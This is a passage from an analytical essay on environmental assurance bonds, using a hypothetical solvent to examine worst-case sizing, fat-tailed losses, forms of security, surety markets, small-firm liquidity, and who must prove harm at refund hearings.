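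Counting only risks that can be quantified would leave out some serious dangers. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, calls a policy of ignoring all unquantifiable harms "literally a recipe for disaster". He gives the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental reviews because it could not quantify the risk.

An authority can follow the Council's ban on pure conjecture and still base the bond on the maximum conjectured loss. It would require some scientific reason to think a harm could occur, and then conjecture how much damage that harm would do. The bond would not account for some of the surprises that worried Perrings, because nobody would have suspected them in time.

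If the authority leaves out every harm for which it has no credible evidence, it also discourages testing, because a firm can get a small bond by testing nothing. For any standard kind of harm that the firm hasn't tested for, the authority could instead assume by default that the solvent is as bad as the worst known compound in the same chemical family. The firm could then replace the default with its own results.

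Adding a speculative harm to a federal agency's report only makes the report some pages longer, but adding one to a bond costs the firm money every year. Firms will therefore contest what counts as credible evidence, and the authority will need reasons it can defend. It could publish the Council's four disclosures for each harm it includes: what nobody knows, why it matters, what evidence exists, and how the authority got from that evidence to a dollar figure. Kysar accepts that an agency would have to meet some standard of scientific plausibility when it first sets the bond, but expects this to be easier than justifying a conventional regulation.

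The test can also make officials too reluctant to consider extremes. Kysar reports that observers thought the Council's wording deterred agencies from useful study of them. A bond authority would face similar pressure, since the firm posting the bond has an immediate interest in keeping it small and the people who might be harmed may not know they are at risk.

### Losses with no natural ceiling

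Even after excluding fanciful harms, the authority may not find a largest loss. Many quantities, such as people's heights, follow a bell curve, on which extreme values are rare enough to ignore. Others have a "fat tail", which means that extreme values remain fairly likely. Farber explains that fat tails are common in systems with feedback, and compares these systems to a microphone near a loudspeaker, where turning the volume down slightly makes a modest difference but turning it up slightly can produce a shriek.

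One common fat-tailed pattern is the power law, in which the chance of a loss above a given size is proportional to that size raised to a fixed negative power. Suppose the chance of the solvent doing more than x million dollars of damage is 1/x, for any x of at least 1. The chance of damage above $100 million is then one in 100, and above $1 billion it is one in 1,000. A thin-tailed pattern could have the same one-in-100 chance of damage above $100 million, but with every further $50 million making the loss ten times less likely, so that the chance of damage above just $150 million is already down to one in 1,000. The authority has to choose how unlikely an outcome must be before the bond can leave it out.

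| Losses the authority leaves out | Bond with a thin tail | Bond with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely than 1 in 100 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Less likely than 1 in 1,000 | $150 million | $1 billion |
| Less likely than 1 in 10,000 | $200 million | $10 billion |

The choice of cut-off matters only moderately with the thin tail, but with the fat tail it matters more than anything else the authority decides, and no cut-off is an obvious choice. Even the average loss is infinite in this example, because each tenfold range of losses ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on) adds another $2.3 million to it.

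The authority would have trouble telling which pattern it faced. With the fat tail, half of all outcomes cost less than $2 million, compared with $15 million for the thin tail, so the solvent with the greater potential for disaster would usually look milder. If firms had already released ten similar solvents, there would be a 90 percent chance under either pattern that none had done more than $100 million of damage. Farber notes that data generally include too few extreme events to show how quickly the tail thins out. He also cites work by the economist Martin Weitzman showing that someone who is unsure of the true pattern may have to act as if the tail were fat, even if it is thin.

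The probabilities in the table are invented. An authority facing real uncertainty would have none, which would make the choice harder to see, but it would still have to choose. Costanza's range for a deep-water oil spill, from $34 billion to $670 billion, gives some idea of the range of estimates an expert panel might face if asked for a single worst case.

Farber suggests leaving out outcomes beyond some plausible worst case, then giving that case heavy weight to compensate. A worst-case bond does much the same. The "largest plausible loss" is therefore partly a policy decision, and the authority shouldn't present it as a purely scientific finding.

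Sometimes a physical limit makes the amount of the bond easier to set. A given quantity of solvent can contaminate only so much water, and a town has only so many wells. If the authority limits how much the firm can produce and where it can sell it, engineers can put an upper bound on the damage without knowing any probabilities. This doesn't work for something that reproduces or spreads by itself, such as an invasive organism, because the amount released doesn't limit the harm.

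### Giving some weight to the best case

Farber would have decision-makers consider the best case as well as the worst. They choose a number between 0 and 1, called alpha, to express how pessimistic they want to be. They multiply the worst outcome by alpha and the best by one minus alpha, then add the results. An alpha of 1 counts only the worst case, as Perrings's formula does for the unfamiliar effects. If the best case for the solvent is that it does no unexpected harm, an alpha of 0.5 reduces the $95 million to $47.5 million, and the bond to $52.5 million.

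This method lets politicians and the public understand the choice they are making. Farber suggests that a central office could publish standard values of alpha so that different agencies are equally cautious. But choosing a worst case is still difficult. In one of Farber's examples, the worst outcome of climate change costs $1,000 trillion and the best is a gain of $1 trillion. Even with an alpha of only 0.01, the cost of doing nothing comes to about $9 trillion, and the estimate of the worst case determines nearly all of that figure.

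The formula is also less suitable for setting a bond than for deciding whether to allow an activity, which is closer to what Farber uses it for. Suppose the solvent might save $200 million in medical costs by replacing a more toxic cleaner. With an alpha of one half, that gain outweighs the $95 million loss, and the formula would give a bond of zero for the unfamiliar effects. The possible gain is a good reason to let the firm sell the solvent, but not to hold less money, because better health among factory workers won't pay for cleaning up the town's wells.

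### Whether the bond should be smaller than the worst case

Critics of worst-case bonds mostly have a different kind of bond in mind. The economic literature that Kysar reviews generally assumes that a bond guarantees compliance with an existing standard, such as restoring a mine to a specified condition. In that case, the regulator roughly knows the cost and wants the cheapest bond that will get the work done. Kysar quotes researchers on oil drilling bonds who say that a bond set too low may not influence the firm, while one set too high may discourage investment.

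According to Kysar, Gerard and Wilson argue that the best bond amount is below the worst case because a firm already has other reasons to be careful. An accident would hurt its reputation, and the victims could sue. Suppose a $100 million accident would also cost a solvent firm $30 million in lost business. A $70 million bond would bring the amount at stake to $100 million, and the firm would take as much care as if it had posted the full amount.

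The argument is sound about the firm's incentives, but the authority would have only $70 million to repair $100 million of damage, since the customers who leave don't contribute to the clean-up. The threat of a lawsuit is more useful because a court can make the firm pay, unless the firm is judgment-proof. An authority could reasonably ask for a smaller bond from a large company with many businesses and assets the authority can reach, but not from a firm that makes only the solvent.

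Kysar draws a separate objection from Shogren and colleagues, that the authority should already know what the damage would cost. He doesn't expect the amount to be optimal, because he sees the bond partly as a way to produce that knowledge.

Kysar's reply works for questions that research can answer, such as whether the solvent reaches the aquifer or kills frogs. It is less convincing about prices. Toxicology can't establish what a population of frogs is worth in dollars, so the objection stands for that kind of damage. The authority can use the cost of restoring the habitat if restoration is possible. Otherwise, any figure will be partly arbitrary, and the authority has more reason to consider a ban.

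The need for research also doesn't show that the bond has to equal the worst case. Suppose keeping a bond in place costs the firm 2 percent of its amount each year. With a full worst-case bond, the trials that rule out the $60 million aquifer loss reduce the bond from $100 million to $40 million and save the firm $1.2 million a year. If the authority required only half the worst case, the trials would reduce the bond from $50 million to $20 million and save $600,000 a year, which is a weaker incentive but may still be enough to pay for the trials. If the authority instead capped the bond at $30 million, the firm would owe $30 million before and after the trials and would save nothing by doing them.

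To encourage research, the bond has to fall when the firm learns something reassuring. A bond set at a fixed fraction of the worst case does this, unless a low cap keeps it from falling. There is also no reason to think that a bond set at the full worst case would produce the right amount of research, because the firm compares the price of a study with its own savings, which depend on interest rates and fees as well as on how much the public would gain from the answer.

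Aversion to risk, Perrings's justification, also supports a bond smaller than the full amount. A cautious person will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a danger, but doesn't usually act as if the worst were certain. Kysar himself quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who gave great weight to the worst-off in his theory of justice but thought looking only at the worst case was the wrong way to decide "how a doctor should treat his patients".

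The best argument for requiring the full amount is that somebody has to pay for the damage. If the authority accepts a $50 million bond for the solvent and the worst happens, the remaining $50 million will come from whatever the firm has left, from taxpayers, or from the people whose wells are contaminated. Critics are right that a smaller bond can be enough to make some firms careful, though mining regulators have tended to ask for too little. An authority that sets a lower bond should decide in advance which of these will cover the shortfall.

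## Choosing the form of security and bearing its cost

Instead of handing over $100 million in cash, the solvent firm could pay a bank or a surety to guarantee the money, ask its parent company to guarantee it, or show the authority that it is rich enough to pay. Boyd found that all the American programs in the survey let firms choose, and that firms often combined several forms. Firms tend to prefer the cheapest form, which is often the least likely to produce any money after a bankruptcy.

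| Form of security | Who pays if the firm fails | Who monitors the firm's finances | What it costs the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | The firm, from money already deposited | Nobody needs to | The return it gives up, minus any interest |
| Letter of credit | A bank | The bank | A yearly fee, and sometimes collateral |
| Surety bond | A surety | The surety | A yearly fee, and sometimes collateral |
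| Parent guarantee | The parent company, if it is still solvent | The authority | Little beyond audited accounts |
| Self-bond | Nobody, unless the firm has assets left | The authority | Little beyond audited accounts |
| Pooled fund | Other firms, and perhaps taxpayers | The fund's managers | A levy or tax |

### Who pays when the firm can't

Cash is the safest form if an independent institution holds it, the authority is the only beneficiary, and nobody can change the terms without the authority's approval. A trust fund is equally safe if the firm fills it at the start. But some programs let firms pay in over several years, and the EPA's inspector general found a significant number of hazardous waste facilities that had closed or gone bankrupt with their trust funds only partly filled.

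With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the authority if the firm defaults. The letter usually lasts a year and renews automatically while the firm's credit remains good. If the bank declines to renew and the firm can't find a replacement, a well-drafted letter lets the authority draw the money. A surety bond works similarly. Both banks and sureties can reclaim their payments from the firm, so they lose money only if it can't repay. Boyd explains that sureties therefore set their fees mainly by the client's risk of bankruptcy. Insurers also pay the claims of solvent clients, so their premiums depend much more on the hazard.

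For a worst-case bond, this distinction can disappear. If the firm has $20 million in assets and its surety pays out $100 million, the surety can recover at most $20 million from the firm. Any harm large enough to use up the bond would also bankrupt the firm, so the surety has to assess the solvent's hazards as well as the firm's accounts. The public would benefit from having a company with $80 million at stake study those hazards, but few sureties may be willing to issue such a bond.

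An authority that accepts these guarantees only needs to check that the contract is valid and that the bank or surety is financially sound. Most of the American programs accept only sureties that the Treasury has certified. The authority still bears some risk, because nobody insures it against the provider's failure.

A self-bond is the firm's own promise to pay, backed by evidence of its wealth. The authority might require the firm's net worth and its working capital each to exceed the amount of the bond, and might count only assets in the United States. Under a parent guarantee, the parent company must pass the same test. Industry likes both arrangements because nobody charges a fee. Boyd, writing in the magazine Resources, described almost constant pressure on regulators to relax the tests, and warned that a company's finances can deteriorate quickly. Environmental regulators also have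 little experience of auditing companies. The US Coast Guard, which runs the program for ships carrying oil, opposed weakening its rules on guarantees because a company could dispose of its assets without the Coast Guard's knowledge.

Self-bonds are also weak when they cover a worst case, because the accident may destroy the wealth that backs the promise. A chemical company worth $150 million would pass a net worth test for the $100 million solvent bond. But if most of its value came from selling the solvent, it would be worth far less by the time the authority asked for the money. A guarantee from a parent company with many unrelated businesses is safer, though the authority still has to monitor the parent's finances until the bond ends.

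Pooled funds spread the cost over a whole industry. Most American states set up funds to help gas station owners meet federal rules on leaking underground tanks, and paid for them with taxes on gasoline. An owner with old, leaky tanks paid the same tax per gallon as one with new tanks, so the funds gave owners no reason to reduce the risk. The funds also undercut private insurers. In 1997 they held about $1.34 billion and had $2.31 billion in outstanding claims. A fund could charge riskier firms more, but nobody would know what to charge for a new kind of solvent. Pooled funds are more useful for harm that appears after the responsible firm no longer exists, as can happen with stored carbon dioxide.

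The authority should therefore require solvent firms to provide cash, a letter of credit or a surety bond. The only exception should be a guarantee from a large, diversified parent company.

### What the bond costs each year

For cash in escrow, the yearly carrying cost is the size of the bond multiplied by the gap between two rates:

K = B × (r − i)

- K is the carrying cost per year.
- B is the bond.
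- r is the return the firm could earn elsewhere.
- i is the interest rate the firm receives on the escrow account.

Suppose the solvent firm could earn 8 percent elsewhere and receives 5 percent from the escrow account. The $100 million bond then costs it $3 million a year. If field trials rule out damage to the aquifer, the bond falls to $40 million and the carrying cost to $1.2 million. The trials would save the firm $1.8 million a year, so if they cost $3 million, it would recover that in 20 months.

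This assumes that the trials succeed and that the authority reduces the bond promptly. If the firm expects a 50% chance of a reassuring result, the expected saving is $900,000 a year and the payback period doubles to 40 months. A firm that expects its bond to end within a year would not save enough in carrying costs to justify the trials.

If the firm uses a surety, the fee replaces the gap between the two rates. Costanza and Cornwell put the fee for ordinary performance bonds at 1 to 5 percent of the bond. At 5 percent, the same trials would save $3 million a year and pay for themselves in one year, but at 1 percent they would save $600,000 a year and take five years. Cheap security therefore weakens the incentive to do research, which was Perrings's main reason for wanting a bond. A surety that understood the solvent might also lower its percentage after good results, which would restore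 some of the incentive.

The firm pays the same carrying cost however unlikely the harm is. Suppose the solvent would earn $2.5 million a year after allowing for its familiar damage. If the $95 million loss had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected damage would be $95,000 a year and the solvent would be well worth producing. If the chance were one in twenty, the expected damage would be $4.75 million a year and it would not be. The firm would not produce the solvent in either case, because the $3 million carrying cost is more than the $2.5 million the solvent would earn.

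The authority doesn't know the odds, so it can't fix this by adjusting the bond to them, but it can let the firm do research before launching the product. If the trials succeed, the carrying cost falls to $1.2 million and the solvent makes $1.3 million a year, which repays the $3 million spent on trials in a little over two years. But if no affordable study could settle the question, a worthwhile product may never reach the market.

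The authority could also pay more interest. At 7 percent instead of 5, the $100 million bond would cost the firm $1 million a year and the solvent would be profitable, but the same trials would save only $600,000 a year. The gap between the rates encourages research and also discourages production, so the authority can't reduce one effect without reducing the other. Even with no gap, the firm would still want to know about hazards that might make it forfeit the bond.

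Costanza and Cornwell expected the gap to be minimal on average, and thought the "forced savings" might even help an economy like the United States, which saved too little. The first claim has some merit. Comparing an 8 percent return on a business venture with 5 percent on a safe account exaggerates the firm's loss, because part of the higher return is compensation for risk. If investors were sure the deposit would be returned, the firm could raise the money for it at close to 5 percent, but they can't be sure when nobody knows what the solvent will do.

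### When the firm can't raise the money

A firm may be able to afford the carrying cost but not the principal. If the solvent earns $4 million a year and the bond costs $3 million a year, the business is profitable, but a firm with $20 million in assets doesn't have $100 million to deposit. This is the liquidity objection, one of the weaknesses that Shogren and colleagues drew from labor economics.

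Suppose a worker posts a bond that is forfeited if the employer catches them shirking. The worker gains $500 from a month of slacking off, and the employer catches one shirker in twenty. The bond must be at least $10,000 to make shirking unprofitable, because a one-in-twenty chance of losing $10,000 costs the worker $500 on average. A worker with few savings can't post that much, even though the bond would make both worker and employer better off. Borrowing the money is difficult too, because a lender can't tell whether the worker will be diligent and has even less opportunity than the employer to find out.

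An environmental bond poses the same difficulty. The solvent firm lacks the cash, and outside lenders know less than the firm does about its product and precautions. A bond that would benefit everyone may therefore be impossible to finance. The difficulty is greater for a worst-case bond, because its size depends on the damage the product could do, not on the firm's wealth. Boyd describes the paper's conclusion as a warning that financial markets might not supply such bonds readily or cheaply.

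Employers have found substitutes for bonds, and Shogren and colleagues considered whether some would work for the environment. One is to pay more than the going wage, so that workers have something to lose if they are fired. A regulator could similarly give careful firms a valuable permit that it could revoke. Another is to pay workers less than they produce at first and more later, so that they build up a stake in the job. A solvent firm could likewise build up its bond from its sales. Both methods avoid a large payment at the start, but revoking a permit doesn't pay for cleaning wells, and a bond that grows slowly may be nearly empty when the harm occurs.

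The first reply to the liquidity objection is that money in escrow earns interest. Interest reduces the yearly cost, but the firm still has to find the $100 million. A company with $10 billion in assets would have less trouble, since it would have to set aside only 1 percent of them and could reasonably treat the deposit as a low-yielding investment.

The second reply is that the firm can hire a surety instead of making a large deposit. At 1 to 5 percent, a $100 million bond would cost $1 million to $5 million a year. Boyd found lower prices. American environmental bonds in the 1990s mostly cost 1 to 3 percent of their face value per year, and a government estimate for offshore oil facilities put the average cost of $35 million in coverage at $35,000, or 0.1 percent.

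Those prices depend on the surety rarely having to pay. American sureties had a loss ratio of 20.5 percent in the first three quarters of 2025, according to figures from the insurance rating agency AM Best reported by Construction Equipment Guide, meaning that claims used up about a fifth of premiums. Suppose a surety thought there was a one-in-fifty chance each year that the solvent would do $100 million of damage. After taking the firm's $20 million, it would lose $80 million, so its expected loss would be $1.6 million a year. To keep claims at a fifth of premiums, it would have to charge $8 million a year, which is 8 percent of the bond and twice what the solvent earns. A surety might accept a thinner margin, but it would also want to charge something extra in case its one-in-fifty estimate was badly wrong.

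A surety could avoid the problem by demanding $100 million in collateral. The firm would then need as much money as before, plus the fee. Partial collateral helps only if the surety is willing to bear the rest of the loss.

Borrowing the deposit doesn't solve the problem either. If a bank lent the firm $100 million to put in escrow and the solvent then contaminated the town's wells, the town would have its clean-up money, but the bank would bear most of the loss. The firm would still lose no more than its own $20 million, so it would have little more reason to be careful than without a bond, unless the bank supervised it closely or charged less for safer conduct. The same is true of a surety. When a bond is several times the firm's assets, outside finance can protect the victims, but the firm's incentive to prevent harm depends on how well the lender or surety monitors it.

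A third reply is that money tied up in bonds could still support other economic activity, as Costanza and Cornwell note. For example, a firm might use its deposit as collateral for a loan. This would help a company that has $100 million but needs cash for a new factory, but not the solvent firm, which has no such deposit to borrow against. A lender would also have to accept that the authority had first claim on the deposit. If the firm forfeited the bond, the lender would lose its collateral just when the firm was least able to repay the loan. Lenders would therefore lend less when the harm was more uncertain.

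In their last reply, Costanza and Cornwell accept that some firms will be excluded and argue that they should be. They say a business that can't bear the financial responsibility for a hazard should not pass the possible cost on to the public. This is a strong argument about fairness. If a firm keeps the profits when its solvent succeeds and the town pays when the solvent causes contamination, the town is subsidizing the firm without having agreed to it.

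The bond is less convincing as a way of choosing between firms. Suppose a large company and a small one want to sell the same solvent, and the small one has better containment equipment. If only the large company can post the $100 million, it gets to sell the solvent even though the small one is safer. Smith points out that a bond that is large and long-lasting enough can influence who has the resources to undertake an activity. An authority could lessen the small company's disadvantage by reducing the bond for better containment, but only if the equipment lowered the worst case, and the company would still have to raise the remaining amount.

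### What happens to small firms

Costanza and Cornwell suggest that small firms could form associations to post bonds together or, preferably, switch to safer activities that need smaller bonds. Ten firms with $20 million each in assets could together guarantee one $100 million loss, but a careful member could lose half its assets because of a careless one. Members would need to inspect each other's plants, which competitors may be reluctant to allow, and expel any firm that took too many risks. If all ten used the same solvent, they might discover the same problem with it, and the association could face ten claims at once.

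Small firms are also at a disadvantage when they buy security individually. A wealthy company can often satisfy the rules with audited accounts, while a small one has to pay a surety or insurer. Sureties also charge lower rates on larger bonds. Boyd reports that in 1994 the first $100,000 of an environmental bond cost 2.5 percent, while the layers above $200,000 cost 1 percent or less. A $100,000 bond therefore cost $2,500, and a $4.7 million bond cost about $43,000, or 0.9 percent of its value.

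In Resources, Boyd writes that the predicted "crippling blow" never came in any of the industries that had to provide financial assurance. American industries had repeatedly warned that it would ruin small businesses. When the EPA wrote its rules for underground tanks in the late 1980s, the American Petroleum Institute estimated that a quarter of the country's service stations would close. Shipping representatives warned that a 1990 law on oil spills might halt maritime trade. In both cases, a market for assurance developed. Average insurance premiums for tanks in good condition fell from about $1,000 a year in 1989 to $400 by the late 1990s. Shipowners' combined premiums were $70 million in 1996, against a worst-case forecast of $450 million.

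An insurance industry representative told Congress in 1995 that many small towboat companies on the southern coastal waterways had disappeared, and that larger operators had bought many of them. The witness also named three barge companies that had stopped carrying heavy oil because of insurance costs and liability. The insurance industry had an interest in the outcome, and consolidation may have had other causes, but the testimony fits the theory that an industry can survive a bonding requirement while its smaller firms sell out or give up their riskiest work.

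The American evidence also comes from much smaller guarantees than a worst-case bond would require. Most gas stations needed $1 million in coverage, and insurers could estimate the risk from thousands of similar tanks. The solvent firm needs a guarantee worth five times its assets, for a product with no track record. The success of tank insurance is a reason for some skepticism about dire predictions from industry, but it doesn't establish that the solvent firm would find a surety.

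Boyd thinks small firms should not be excused from posting security, since they are the most likely to leave others to pay. An American agency still has to analyze how bonding rules would affect them. In 1998 a federal court overturned new bonding rules for hardrock mines because the Bureau of Land Management had not done this adequately. The government had to start again and did not finalize a second set of rules until 2001.

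### How much surety is available

The American surety business was very profitable in 2025 and early 2026. AM Best's *Infrastructure Projects Spur Growth and Help Fuel Profits for U.S. Surety Insurers* reported that premiums rose by nearly 10 percent in the first nine months of 2025 from a year earlier, and that the industry's net profit margin exceeded 30 percent every year from 2014 to 2024. Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End* (2026) put the 2024 margin at 45.6 percent, with more than $2.35 billion in underwriting profit. Prices barely changed, rising by less than 1 percent in 13 of the previous 14 quarters, according to Construction Equipment Guide.

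Most forecasts for 2026 predicted little change. *Insurance Marketplace Realities 2026* (2025), from the insurance broker WTW, predicted flat rates for both construction bonds and other commercial bonds. *Contract surety*, from the broker Lockton, predicted a stable construction market, although reinsurance (the insurance that sureties themselves buy) was tightening in places. But Brown & Brown's *2026 Market Trends* described reduced competition and predicted that prices were likely to start rising in 2026.

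A strong company should therefore be able to find a surety for a conventional bond at a reasonable price. But these figures mostly describe construction, where sureties have long experience judging whether a contractor will finish a building. AM Best thought insurers might expand into emerging risks, but an insurer that guarantees the contractor building a data center may not want to guarantee a new chemical.

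The largest worst-case bonds would also strain the surety industry. A $100 million loss on the solvent would equal about 4 percent of the industry's 2024 underwriting profit. The loss of a $50 billion bond, the size Costanza imagined for deep-water drilling, would equal more than twenty years of such profits. XPR Media's press release *Surety Bond Reinsurance* describes Treasury rules that require a surety exceeding its limit to reinsure the excess or share it with other companies. This makes larger bonds possible, but only if several companies are comfortable with the hazard.

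### Why sureties refuse

Many refusals stem from the client's finances. IA Magazine's *Surety Bonds* (2025) explains that construction companies bought by private equity firms often have balance sheets heavy in goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of a company's identifiable assets. A surety can't seize goodwill and sell it to recover a loss. Lockton also reports that sureties scrutinize contractors with private equity owners more closely. A young solvent company whose value lies mostly in its expected sales would have the same trouble getting a bond.

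Rising claims can also make sureties withdraw. An industry source in IA Magazine expected the construction surety market to tighten if claims, apparently measured as a share of premiums, rose from 23 percent in the first half of 2025 to 30 percent or more. Sureties that become cautious at that level are poorly suited to covering products that might produce no claims for years and then an enormous one.

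Uncertainty about the law can have the same effect as uncertainty about the hazard. After the 1990 oil spill law, marine insurers worried that they could not predict how officials would value damage to wildlife and other natural resources with no market price. Boyd suggests that clearer methods for valuing damage would reduce opposition to assurance. Limiting the firm's liability would also make cover easier to buy, but someone else would have to pay for damage above the limit. A bond authority can instead cap what the surety owes at the bond amount and leave the firm liable for the rest.

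Long-term bonds are the hardest for a surety to assess because it has to judge both the hazard and the firm's chance of survival. A company with a 3 percent chance of failing in any one year has about a 60 percent chance of failing at some point over thirty years. It will therefore probably fail before a thirty-year bond ends, leaving the surety with nobody from whom to reclaim a later loss. The surety also has to guess what scientists will discover in that time and how future officials will price the damage. Gerard and Wilson had good reason to doubt that sureties would guarantee stored carbon dioxide so far ahead.

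Yearly renewal solves this problem for the surety by moving the risk to the authority. If tests in year twelve suggest that the solvent is accumulating in groundwater, the surety can give notice and leave before anyone proves damage. The authority could insist on the right to draw the full amount whenever a guarantee lapses without a replacement, as a good letter of credit allows. That protects the public but leaves the bank or surety with the long-term risk, which it would take into account before signing the first contract.

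Past shortages show that sureties and insurers can refuse coverage for several reasons. Congress's audit agency found in 1988 that bonds for coal mines had become much harder to get because sureties had tightened their requirements, and that those still available required large amounts of collateral. It concluded that small and medium-sized operators faced a liquidity crisis. The agency later surveyed hazardous waste companies and found that 44 percent of those that had sought pollution insurance between 1982 and 1991 had been refused at least once. Boyd attributes much of the insurance shortage to laws that made companies liable for old pollution, because insurers feared they would have to pay for it.

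In another government study, officials who issued hazardous waste permits said that every financially viable facility in their states had found some valid form of security. The firms that failed to find it were financially weak, so their being refused gave the authority useful information about them. After the 1990 oil spill law, by contrast, the traditional insurers declined to provide the new guarantees, and specialist companies took their place. An authority that had treated the insurers' refusals as proof that tankers were too dangerous would have been wrong.

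If sureties refuse to guarantee the firm's solvent, the authority should therefore find out why before drawing conclusions. If they would guarantee the same product for a richer company, the problem is the firm's finances, and the firm may need a larger partner. If they would sign for five years but not thirty, the problem is the length of the commitment. If they refuse only because they have no record to judge by, the authority has learned nothing new about the hazard. It has more reason to worry if a surety has studied the solvent and found something alarming.

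Sureties' refusal to issue a bond can be a market failure even when each is acting sensibly. If a $3 million study would reassure every surety, none may want to pay for it, because competitors could use the results to offer the firm a cheaper bond. The solvent firm has a better reason to pay, since it would then have a product it could sell. If it can't afford the study, public research money could help cover it, at far less cost than a public guarantee of the whole $100 million.

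Waiving the bond for companies that cannot obtain one would be a poor solution. North Carolina's rules for dry cleaners, which use solvents that can contaminate groundwater, required $1 million in insurance or other security but allowed a waiver if a business could not comply and was uninsurable. The waiver protected small businesses from closure, but it also meant that a dry cleaner whose risks no insurer would accept could operate without setting aside any money for the damage.

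## Deciding refunds and who must prove what

The solvent firm has posted its $100 million and will eventually want some of it back. Deciding who must prove what involves three separate questions, which supporters of bonds often treat as one when they say that a bond shifts the burden of proof from the public to the firm. The first is whether the feared harm is plausible enough to justify a bond. The second is whether the harm has failed to occur or will be smaller than the authority feared. The third is whether solvent found in a town's wells came from this firm.

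| What needs proving | Ordinary liability | Strict precautionary ban | Assurance bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst case is plausible | Nobody has to prove it before the activity starts | The regulator, to a low standard | The authority, to a low standard |
| The harm has not occurred or will be smaller than feared | Nobody; the firm keeps its money unless someone sues and wins | The firm, before it can start | The firm, before it gets its money back |
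| This firm caused the harm | The injured person | Seldom arises, since the activity doesn't go ahead | Unsettled |

The authority needs only credible evidence that the solvent could reach the aquifer before it can demand a bond. Kysar contrasts this with the heavier burden in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), in which a federal appeals court threw out most of a ban on asbestos products because the EPA had not justified it well enough. Kysar leaves open what standard a refund should meet.

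The burden of proof shifts most to the firm at the refund stage. Unlike a strict ban, a bond lets the firm sell the product while it gathers the evidence. This gives the firm income to pay for research but exposes the public to the product's risks in the meantime.

### Proving that this firm did it

Someone who sues over an injury must show it is more likely than not that the defendant breached a legal duty and that the breach caused the injury, as Cranor explains in *Protecting early warners and late victims*. Under strict liability, which in the United States covers unusually dangerous activities and some harm from products, they don't have to show that the defendant was careless, but they must still prove causation, which is often the hardest part. Scottish farmers who blamed a hazardous waste incinerator for injuries to their cattle lost after 198 days in court and 21 expert witnesses,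 because the injuries had other possible explanations.

Some American federal courts ask for studies of human populations showing that exposure at least doubles the risk of the disease. If exposure multiplies the risk by R, it accounts for roughly (R − 1) ÷ R of the cases among exposed people, which is more than half only when R is above 2. A solvent that raised the rate of a cancer by 50 percent would cause a third of the cases among people exposed to it, but none of those people could win in such a court.

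A bond may not change this. Costanza and Cornwell put the burden of proof on the firm, but they were describing refunds. Boyd writes that an authority must establish liability for the damage before it can take a bond, and cites a 1992 case about the C & K Coal Company. Pennsylvania had refused to release the company's bond because water was discharging beside a road at the edge of the mine. The state's Environmental Hearing Board ruled that the refusal was an abuse of discretion, because the state had not proved that the water came from the mine. If the same rule applied to the solvent, the firm would benefit when the source of the contamination was unknown.

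A fairer rule would divide the burden of proof. The authority would have to show that the wells contain the compound and that customers used the firm's solvent nearby. The firm would then forfeit the clean-up cost unless it could show that the compound came from somewhere else. The firm has the sales records, so it is better placed than the town to find out where the compound came from.

This works less well for illnesses that have many causes. In 1982, Britain's state nuclear fuel company and its unions set up a scheme that pays radiation workers part of the compensation when the cause is doubtful. A worker whose cancer has a 20 to 30 percent chance of being due to radiation at work receives a quarter of the full amount. The share rises in steps to the full amount at 50 percent. Cranor reports that most payments have gone to people below 50 percent, who would have lost in court. A bond could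 pay out in similar steps, but the British scheme relies on a long record linking radiation doses to cancer. For a new solvent, nobody could calculate the percentages until many people had fallen ill.

### The refund hearing

Costanza and Cornwell propose a quasi-judicial body that would decide when the firm gets a refund and how much. It would use the latest independent science on the worst damage the activity could do, and the burden of proof would fall on the firm. They leave the procedure for others to work out, though they call such details critical.

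American coal mining offers a model, since operators must apply for release of the bonds that guarantee their clean-up. Under *Section 519 of SMCRA*, the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, objectors can demand a public hearing, which the authority must hold near the mine within 30 days and advertise in a local newspaper. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 62* lets the landowner take part in the inspection and requires the evaluation to cover the probability of future water pollution as well as any already occurring.

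Choosing the panel may be harder than writing the procedure. Scientists who helped set the bond at $100 million are poorly suited to judge a claim that it was too high. In a passage in Cranor's chapter, David Gee describes a 2008 ruling by the World Trade Organization's appeals body that scientists could not impartially review criticism of reports they had coauthored. But when a compound is new, many of the remaining experts may have worked for the firm.

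Suppose the firm has spent $3 million on trials and asks the panel to cut its bond from $100 million to $40 million. The $60 million in dispute is the conjectured cost of a contaminated aquifer. The firm submits results from 300 test sites where no solvent got below the topsoil, along with laboratory work showing that soil bacteria digest the solvent within weeks. A town's water engineer objects that none of the sites was on fractured limestone, where water can reach an aquifer much faster.

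The panel could grant the whole request, grant part of it, or refuse it and name the missing test. If limestone districts account for $15 million of the possible loss, the panel could return $45 million and keep $55 million. Or it could return the full $60 million on condition that the firm doesn't sell the solvent in those districts. If the trials had uncovered a toxic breakdown product, the panel could raise the bond, but it would need evidence. Boyd cites a 1999 case in which a federal appeals court rejected the Forest Service's attempt to increase a mine's bond, partly because the environmental problems there had not worsened.

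If the panel wrongly refuses a refund, the firm keeps paying $1.8 million a year to keep the disputed $60 million in place. If the panel wrongly grants one, up to $60 million of damage is unsecured. Cleaning the aquifer costs the same with or without the bond, but a mistaken refund leaves someone else to pay and gives the firm less reason to prevent the damage.

These two costs suggest how much certainty the panel should demand. Suppose one more year of tests on limestone would settle the question. Waiting would cost the firm $1.8 million, or 3 percent of $60 million. If the panel counts a dollar of unsecured damage the same as a dollar of the firm's costs, it should wait unless it is at least 97 percent confident that the aquifer is safe. If the tests would take ten years, waiting would cost $18 million, and 70 percent confidence would be enough. The panel can only judge how confident it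 is, but the example shows why no single standard suits every refund.

Civil courts usually require a claim to be a little over 50 percent likely to be true. Costanza and Cornwell complain that environmental regulators get their desire for certainty from criminal law, where an 80 percent chance of guilt is not enough to convict. American courts also have an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", which would be a sensible default for refunds. The panel could relax it when further research would be very slow.

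### Harm that appears after the refund

Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, appears on average 34 years after the first exposure, according to insurance figures that Owen McIntyre cites in the same chapter by Cranor. It rarely appears within ten years. If the solvent caused a similar disease, the firm would get a fifteen-year bond back before most of the victims fell ill, and its clean record would be little evidence that the solvent was safe. The authority should therefore give credit for harmless years only if the suspected harm would have appeared by then. Otherwise the firm should have to produce evidence about how the solvent acts on the body.

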